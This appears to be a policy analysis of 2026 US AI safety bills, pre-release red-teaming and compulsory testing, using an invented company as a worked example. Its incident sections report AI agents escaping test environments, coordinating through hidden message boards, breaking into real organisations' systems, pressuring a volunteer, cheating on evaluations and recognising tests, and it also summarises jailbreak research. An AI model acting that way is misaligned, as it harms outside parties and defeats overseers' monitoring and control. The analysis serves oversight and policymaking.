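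- CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much goes into building them, and could require a set level of human oversight.

The rule on internal use matters because a developer can use a new model long before customers see it, including to build the next one. A test just before release would come too late if the model had already escaped or sabotaged its successor. Hashim and colleagues think the limits on growth would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They also say the draft's biggest problem is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once.

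The sponsors' outline adds incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model broke into a hospital's computers while trying to finish an unrelated task, the hospital could seek damages from the developer.

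The oldest of the five proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closest to requiring red-teaming by name. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers that did not participate could not deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would include red-teaming and third-party evaluations, according to Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*.

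In this proposal, testing comes before permanent rules. The text on Congress.wiki directs the department to plan permanent oversight based on test results about weapons potential, self-replication, scheming and automated AI development. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Officials would know more when they wrote the standards, but during the first phase a developer could be required to take a test with no defined passing standard.

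Senate leaders have been negotiating another bill but had published no text as of mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms reported by Reuters, which relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Under those terms, developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

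The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The three had not agreed on who would run the tests or how much power the government would have. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

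### One model's path to release

An invented company, Larkfield, shows how much these differences would matter. Over the past three years it has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion developing AI. The first stage of training its new model took 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Reinforcement learning took another 4 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26, so the July bill covers the model. Larkfield also meets both criteria for a very large developer.

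Assume that MONITOR and SAFE also cover the model, and that whichever bill became law is fully in force. Larkfield finishes training on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 June. In April its testers find that the model gives amateurs more help with a dangerous pathogen than the company's framework allows. Engineers train it to refuse such requests, and in a second round of tests, the help it gives is just under the limit.

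**Under the July FRONTIER Act**, Larkfield's engineers can start using the model on 1 March without waiting for its IVO's next report. The IVO last reported in January and doesn't have to report again until July. Larkfield must also send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

If the IVO decided in early May that the new model had undermined its favorable January finding, it would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department and Larkfield. Larkfield would then have seven days to reply, and the IVO seven more to assess the reply. The reply and the assessment would both have to reach the department within 21 days of the supplemental report. Even if the IVO's opinion was unfavorable, Larkfield could release the model on 1 June by publishing its risk report that day, with the results of both rounds of tests. Only an emergency order could stop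 the release, and the secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which is a far higher bar than failing the IVO's cost-benefit standard.

Under MONITOR, Larkfield has to seek approval, and an IVO assesses the model. The narrow margin in the second round of tests matters much more than under FRONTIER, because a regulator with doubts can withhold approval. If Larkfield has no approval by 1 June, it has to wait, whereas FRONTIER puts the burden of acting in time on the government.

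**Under SAFE**, government evaluators first test the model in March, before Larkfield's engineers can use it in their own work, so the evaluators could find the pathogen problem a month before Larkfield did. They test the model again before release, against a federal standard instead of Larkfield's own limit. The secretary of commerce can still block the release. If Larkfield releases the model on 1 June and it breaks into another company's servers in August, Larkfield is liable for the damage.

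The fines would hurt a company of this size without threatening its survival, at least at first. Suppose Larkfield learned on 10 June that someone had stolen the model's weights, and reported the theft on 13 July. Under FRONTIER the report was due on 13 June, so the company is 30 days late and faces a fine of up to $30 million, or $1 million a day. That daily maximum is about 18 percent of Larkfield's average daily revenue of about $5.5 million. The $10 million daily fine for defying an emergency order would be almost twice its daily revenue.

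The size tiers can matter as much as any of this. If Larkfield had earned $4.9 billion instead of $6 billion, the July bill wouldn't have required it to hire an IVO, even though its model would be just as dangerous.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Subramanyam had hoped for a committee vote that month. Eleven other AI bills or measures cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

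Obernolte has not formally sponsored the revised version, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to his press release. The SAFE sponsors had released their text a day earlier, but only as a discussion draft. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess and said in September that he might hold another.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 after the November midterm elections. They will then choose which bills get hearings and votes, a power Thune and Cruz now hold in the Senate. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, but none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. The election probably helped cause that shift, although the disclosures about models escaping their test environments had also strengthened the case for tougher rules.

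The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it hasn't passed lapses, so the sponsors of all these bills will have to introduce them again. Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto from Trump, who favors self-policing, would take two-thirds of each chamber. Maloy's support for SAFE therefore matters more than one vote normally would, as does the loss of Obernolte's name from FRONTIER.

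## How much can red-teaming before release reveal?

Red-teaming can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that one is safe. A tester who gets a chatbot to write working malware has shown that it is dangerous, but if she tries for a week and fails, the model may be secure or she may have missed the approach that works. Any law that makes testing a condition of release relies on results like hers, so it matters how much a regulator can conclude from them.

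### How an exercise runs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model would help someone attack a water utility. The exercise would go roughly like this:

1. The team picks a threat model, which describes the attacker, his aims and his resources. Stopping an amateur with a monthly subscription takes different defenses from stopping a foreign intelligence service.
2. The developer gives the team access. The testers might get the chat window that customers use, a version without guardrails, or the model's weights.
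3. The testers attack until they run out of time, money or computing power.
4. They score each success by how much harm it could do.
5. The developer changes the model or its guardrails to block the attacks that worked.
6. The testers attack the new version, using both the old methods and fresh ones.

Test results can depend on how much time testers have and how much computation the model can use. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on early models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some testers with a time limit kept attacking the same area because harmful answers came easily there, so harder areas may have gone untested. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task by themselves) scored differently when testers raised the limit on the agents' computation.

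There is still no agreed way to score how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026 to address this. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the last.

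Under this scale, the same behavior can get different scores at different times. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

In the last step, OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then ran new automated attacks. Both are necessary because a fix can block one attack but not a slightly different version of it.

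### Guardrails and capability

Testers can measure how well a model's safeguards hold, or how much harm the model could do without them. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 covers safeguards and capabilities separately.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights, but Mythos, which only vetted customers can use, has looser guardrails in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic can therefore test Mythos to learn what the model can do, and Fable to learn how much of that the public can get out of it.

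Someone who tested only Fable 5 would have had little idea of the hacking abilities a successful jailbreak could unlock. According to Anthropic, the earlier Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Opus 4.8, on skills such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) detected the hacking tasks and passed them to the older model.

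A model can also be cleared for public release even though its underlying capabilities are dangerous. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the 5.1 model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company released Fable 5.1 with the biological guardrails it had used for Fable 5. In another test, a version without guardrails ran influence campaigns well enough to reach the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to be informative and used simulated targets instead of people. That may be right, but it leaves much of the interpretation to the developer.

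A model's score also doesn't show how much it would help an amateur. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. They worked at computers on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so a test with novices can understate what a more skillful user would get.

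Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that randomly assigned novices to use AI models or just the internet. The novices attempted five laboratory tasks modeled on reverse genetics, a way of making viruses and other organisms from genetic material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the work, but the researchers registered its design in advance.

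Laboratory work takes manual skill that written advice doesn't supply, so Zhang's result may not apply to it. But the results of a laboratory trial go out of date quickly. This trial tested models from mid-2025, and stronger models were already available when its results appeared in February 2026. It also took eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, which is too long for the 30 days of early access in Trump's June order.

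### What a clean result is worth

There is a simple rule for tests that find nothing. Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help from the model. The chance that n independent attempts all come up empty is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

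p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the model could still fail up to 0.1% of the time. If people used it 100 million times in the same way, it could fail up to 100,000 times. Lowering that maximum rate to one in a million would take three million attempts without a failure. If attempt 2,500 makes the model fail and the developer fixes the problem, the count starts again, because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

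Even this bound is too optimistic when people attack the model deliberately, because it holds only if later uses resemble the tests, and attackers look for weak points. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past the guardrails. A team that tries 3,000 phrasings at random has about a 74% chance of missing it and reporting no failures. The first attacker to find it can use it in every request and post it online, and the guardrails will fail nearly every time for anyone who copies it.

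Attackers can also keep trying, which quickly erodes the protection a high refusal rate gives. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each try were independent, someone with ten tries would still have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915^10). This isn't the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has other defenses, including classifiers and a system for detecting abuse.

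Automation makes finding jailbreaks less work. In February 2026 AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many harmful requests) against the best-defended systems. CAISI notes that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to each target. Partly for this reason, it worked with AISI, several AI companies and the security firm Gray Swan to analyze a large public competition in which people attacked real models.

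### How long guardrails last

A regulator can learn more from how long skilled testers need to break a model than from how many attacks it withstood, because attackers keep looking for one that works. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. According to the UK government, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

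Xander Davies of AISI reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. Seven hours would discourage a casual user, but it is only a day's work for an expert. Guardrails also varied by subject. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

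Davies found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and attributes improvements in resistance to engineering investment. So a company can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

Results also depend on who does the testing, as Fable 5 shows. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's guardrails in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which the company defines as a method that bypasses the guardrails very broadly. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model performs as an agent. Both accounts can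 be true if AISI's method worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

Shortly after launch, a hacker announced another jailbreak, but Anthropic said it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Amazon's researchers then found the bypass that apparently led the Commerce Department to act in June. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use that bypass.

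These tests were not a controlled comparison, and the teams may have had different access and aims. But a regulator who heard from only one team could have concluded that Fable 5 was very secure or that it was broken within hours, depending on which team it was.

### What changes after the test

A red team tests one version of a model in one setting, but customers often use a different version or setting. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation. A business that built a product on the same model without those instructions would get weaker protection. If the weights are public, users can also retrain the model. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked well for open protein models, but that retraining might undo the protection.

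Giving a model tools also changes the risk. A model in a chat window can only give bad advice, but one with access to a company's email can send the customer list to a stranger. Microsoft's red team therefore argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) for attacking the whole product as a real attacker would, not just the model.

AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score doesn't always reflect the skill the test was meant to measure. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

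### When the tests themselves caused harm

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, so a test before release would not have protected Hugging Face.

On 12 May, during training, an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for others in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI used to supply software packages. Agents began using the service as a message board, and on 26 May one of them used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled the later security response didn't understand its significance. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were back online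 and had a new message board.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere. They found exposed passwords for Hugging Face accounts, exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and took control of some of its servers. Many already had the answer to their task but kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

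OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, more than two months after the first note. A test of one agent working alone would probably have missed the problem, because the agents became much more effective once they shared discoveries. The SAFE AI Act's test before internal use might also have come too late, since the first messages appeared while the model was still in training.

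OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. They therefore hadn't escaped in the way OpenAI's models had.

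One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The newest of the three models stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed the evidence of them in Anthropic's logs.

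Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 3,000 randomly chosen runs would have had an 88% chance of missing all six.

But the failure rate in one set of tests is a poor guide to the rate in the next. In July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs, or about one in 12. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and used them to try to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means.

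All of these capability tests ran with some guardrails off. Anthropic says the guardrails on its public models would have blocked the behavior it found. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the danger inside a developer's own systems than about the danger to its customers. In September, they led Anthropic to raise its assessment from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a misaligned model would cause catastrophic harm.

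### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that treating red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk verged on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what should happen afterward. In three of their six cases, the developer published no examples of the harmful behavior that testers had found. They accepted that companies might still use red-teaming well in private. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that red-teaming is only a small part of what safety requires, and that most exercises focus too narrowly on technical flaws in the model.

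Microsoft's reply acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" and offers lessons from more than 100 products. AISI's finding that some guardrails went from lasting minutes to lasting hours is a better answer. Red-teaming doesn't explain all of that improvement, but developers would struggle to fix weaknesses that nobody had found. OpenAI says that its work with CAISI and AISI, including joint attacks on its biological guardrails, led to real security improvements. The 2024 criticism still applies when a company announces that it has red-teamed a model and gives no details, but it is much less convincing when the exercise has a stated threat model and published results.

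Some of the missing standards have begun to appear, though they don't specify how many hours of testing are enough. Anthropic's draft scale gives companies and governments a common way to describe a jailbreak, but claims that use it need careful reading. In September the company wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which left open the possibility of one a level lower. Government institutes from several countries met in Seoul in July to work on shared evaluation methods, and AISI was still setting out the most urgent technical practices in October.

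### What a passed test can certify

An accurate red-teaming certificate would be narrow. It might state that eight experienced testers spent 400 hours in May attacking a particular version of a model, protected by particular classifiers, and got no useful help with a pathogen. That would be good evidence that the jailbreaks they tried no longer worked and that an amateur would have trouble finding a new one. The certificate would not show how often the model fails in public use, or cover the same model after an update or with access to a bank account.

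A capability test can support a stronger claim. If skilled testers remove a model's guardrails, give it plenty of time and computing power, and still can't get it to plan a serious attack, then a jailbreak matters much less. In 2024 AISI published a template for making this "inability" argument about cyberattacks. The argument works only while models lack the ability, and Anthropic no longer makes it about help with known chemical and biological weapons. The case for releasing models like Fable 5.1 depends on their guardrails, and AISI has found a way past the guardrails of every system it has tested.

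## Should testing be compulsory, and who should do it?

An imperfect test can still be worth requiring if developers would otherwise test less or withhold bad results. On 16 September 2026, twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits of advanced models and binding safety standards set by the government. They argued that voluntary agreements go only as far as the companies allow.

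### The case for compulsion

The argument for compulsory testing has four premises: the harm falls on outsiders, competition rewards haste, companies can drop voluntary promises, and outsiders can't check whether companies have kept those promises. All four have some support, but they don't all support the same law.

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, and it wasn't the only outsider affected. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the legal research group LawAI, OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to use as a message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during testing in May.

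Courts could make developers pay for damage like this, which would give them a reason to be careful without a mandate. But liability works badly for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and a $100 million test would prevent it. The expected damage is $500 million, so the test is worth its price. But a company with only $50 billion has an expected loss of $50 million, so it would skip the test if it considered only its own money. None of the 2026 incidents came close to that size, so this part of the argument depends on forecasts of what models could do.

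Amodei (2026), whose company competes in frontier AI, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that the pace of AI development should not be left to Amodei.

Competition doesn't always reward haste. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, though it could presumably have found many more customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices also spread through hiring, because recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. This probably works for practices that recruits can see, but it gives a company much less reason to spend a month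 on a test whose result nobody outside will learn.

Companies have kept some promises and dropped others. Anthropic said in September that it would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's, and they had started work by late November. But in February 2026 the company had dropped a promise that had been central to its safety policy since 2023: to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Google agreed in 2023 to publish safety reports on its major releases, but its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after the model's March 2025 release, which Google had called experimental. A law would matter most when a company has come to think its promise was a mistake, as Anthropic had in February.

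The best-supported premise is that outsiders can't check for themselves. The public learned of many of the 2026 break-ins from the developers, and Anthropic discovered its own only by searching old logs. A company deserves credit for volunteering bad news, but outsiders still can't tell what it has left out.

This premise justifies less than the September letter asked for. If the problem is that nobody can check, Congress could give testers a right of access and require developers to report what they find, without letting anyone stop a release. The case for a power to stop releases also depends on the premises about outsiders and haste, and it is strongest for harms that haven't happened yet.

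### The case against

The clearest account of the measurement problem is Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines an OpenAI proposal of the same name, published on 2 June. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is trying to make a mandate work but found no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI). Methods for testing whether AI can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons aren't settled either. Agreeing on definitions can be just as slow. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

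Testing can be made compulsory before there is a standard for passing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would start testing before permanent standards were written. The lack of standards is still an objection to compulsory approval, though not to compulsory testing, because an official who refuses a model needs a standard to judge it against.

OpenAI's proposal contains the best argument about delay. The company wants to keep releasing models in steps and learning from each one. It accepts a compulsory CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released, but wants a statutory deadline. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

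Khan objects that such a gate is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with releases. Suppose CAISI can finish 12 evaluations a year, and five developers each release four covered models a year. Eight of the 20 models would come out without a finished evaluation, probably in months when several developers released models at once. If CAISI had no deadline, the backlog would grow by eight models a year, and after two years a new model would wait 16 months. Khan suggests giving CAISI enough funding to evaluate every covered release, or a limited extension when it runs late. Either would be better than automatic permission, but the extension only helps if the backlog is temporary.

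Costs could also protect the biggest companies from new competitors. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. The fee may be bearable, since a $10 million evaluation is 1% of the budget of a company that has spent $1 billion. But a three-month wait would cost that company $300 million if it spends $100 million a month and has nothing else to sell, while an established rival can rely on sales of its older models. A high threshold protects small firms from these costs, but not a start-up that has just crossed it.

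Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to regulate. Developers can't recall them or see how people use them, so incident reporting hardly works, and testing before release matters more than it does for other models. But users can also strip out a model's guardrails, so a standard that relied on guardrails would fail almost any open model with dangerous capabilities. Congress could end up banning such releases without debating a ban. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei all year about open-source models and China.

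The objection about China is that Chinese developers will catch up while American ones wait. Trump withdrew the May version of his testing order over this concern. Amodei also doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes and endorses his argument. The objection is much stronger against testing before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, which would slow the research itself, than against testing before public release, which delays sales but lets the developer's researchers keep using the model.

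The last objection is that officials could use approval to punish a company or penalize its political views. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited the June action against Anthropic, which came without public explanation, when it examined how federal AI legislation could affect free speech. There was already cause for suspicion, because a federal judge had granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March in its dispute with the Defense Department over the "supply chain risk" label, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

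LawAI draws the opposite lesson from June, arguing that Congress urgently needs to write a framework for taking models off the market because officials can already do it. A statute could require written findings, a hearing and a prompt appeal. This is a good reply if the new procedure replaces the old powers. But if Congress only added a veto to the existing export controls, a hostile official would have two ways to block a model.

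### Who should do the testing

| Tester | Expertise | Independence | Access | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best | None | Complete | Large, but testing competes with other work |
| A licensed private assessor | Varies; few qualified firms exist | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Whatever the law or contract grants | Has to grow almost from nothing |
| The government | Strong on weapons and classified threats; short of AI specialists | Free of the developer, but not of politics | Whatever the law or agreement grants | Small at present |

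Developers will do most of the testing under any law, because they need the results to build the model. Policymakers have to decide who checks the developers' work.

Private assessors have a conflict of interest if the developer hires them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June policy framework called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and for a system of rating and assigning them so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient.

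Khan questions whether the country needs private assessors. The federal government uses them to check the security of cloud-computing services because there are too many for officials to check themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could probably start sooner, and they could work more closely with classified information about weapons.

They would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work at the companies. The $100 million a year in the June House draft would help, but Khan expects pay to be a harder problem than computing power. Hiring from the companies also creates a revolving door, so the testers would need conflict-of-interest rules. The companies can also influence the tests less visibly. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with developers, and a company that helps design the test for a dangerous capability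 helps decide what counts as dangerous. Khan would let companies contribute but have CAISI publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them and keep the final say.

The government looks like the better tester of whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, while there are so few developers. Private assessors suit ongoing checks of whether each company follows its own procedures, especially if someone other than the company assigns the assessors. Dividing the work this way would also make it harder for one administration to control every judgment about a model.

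### What should follow a bad result

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, plans to release a model on 1 June and an evaluator objects in May. If the objection is only published, the release can go ahead with a public warning attached. Under an approval rule, Larkfield can't release the model until it persuades the regulator. A court-order rule falls between the two, because Larkfield can release the model on 1 June unless officials have persuaded a judge to block it by then.

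OpenAI's proposal relies on publication. CAISI would recommend changes but couldn't block the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. Khan considers this workable for most risks but weak for catastrophes such as an epidemic, because warnings and lawsuits can't reverse the harm.

In his June essay, Amodei preferred a system closer to government approval. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed to meet high safety standards. The stakes are comparable, but aviation regulators can draw on decades of crash investigations, and AI testers have nothing like that yet.

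### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic then wrote a bill that relied on court orders. It was circulating the text privately in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how it would work:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and check the developers' models. A developer can pay its evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
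2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to report it to the department.
3. To block the model, the department petitions a federal court. It must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.
4. The risk must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas Anthropic had proposed four months earlier that evaluators be assigned. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group that signed the September letter, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also criticized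 the draft for not letting Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, though he thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act as quickly in these cases as they can in workplace-safety emergencies, and conceded that the bar mustn't be so high that the power goes unused when it is needed. He wrote that the harm thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to rewrite the section overriding state laws.

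Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who follows AI policy, answered that workplace-safety law is a poor model because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Even that law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He would suspend a dangerous model immediately and let the company argue afterward.

The critics are more convincing about the burden of proof. Commerce's best evidence might come from an evaluator the developer had chosen, and the department would have to win its case while the model was in use or about to be. Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse after June, but a short suspension with a prompt hearing would address that fear too, and the July FRONTIER Act already contains a version of this.

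It isn't clear that the draft would have protected Anthropic. Stanciuc wrote that it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it wouldn't replace export controls. If Cimino was right, the Commerce Department could still have sent its June letter.

Anthropic's public position has since become stricter. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower progress at the frontier generally. He wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't shield a company from liability. He also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

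### Requiring publication without testing

Congress could also make companies publish their safety plans and leave the testing to them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote a model statute that does this. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would cover any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months. The company would have to publish:

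- the capabilities it considers dangerous, and how it tests for them;
- what it will do when a model crosses one of its thresholds, including when it will stop training or deployment;
- how it will use outside assessors, and what limits it puts on them;
- how it handles safety incidents and the risks of using models internally.

The FTC would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice. The model would not need outside testing, and officials could not delay it. Ball argues that lawsuits over careless conduct work better for a fast-changing technology than licenses or fixed rules, and that limiting the duty to the largest developers spares start-ups.

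Publishing companies' plans is the easiest proposal to put into effect. Khan rates it the most ready to implement of OpenAI's policy proposals, because companies already publish such documents and lawmakers could copy the format. But the company writes the plan and decides what to black out. Ball would make the company keep an unredacted copy for five years, while Khan wants it to file one with a regulator, who could check whether it had removed anything important. Even an honest plan wouldn't have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents built.

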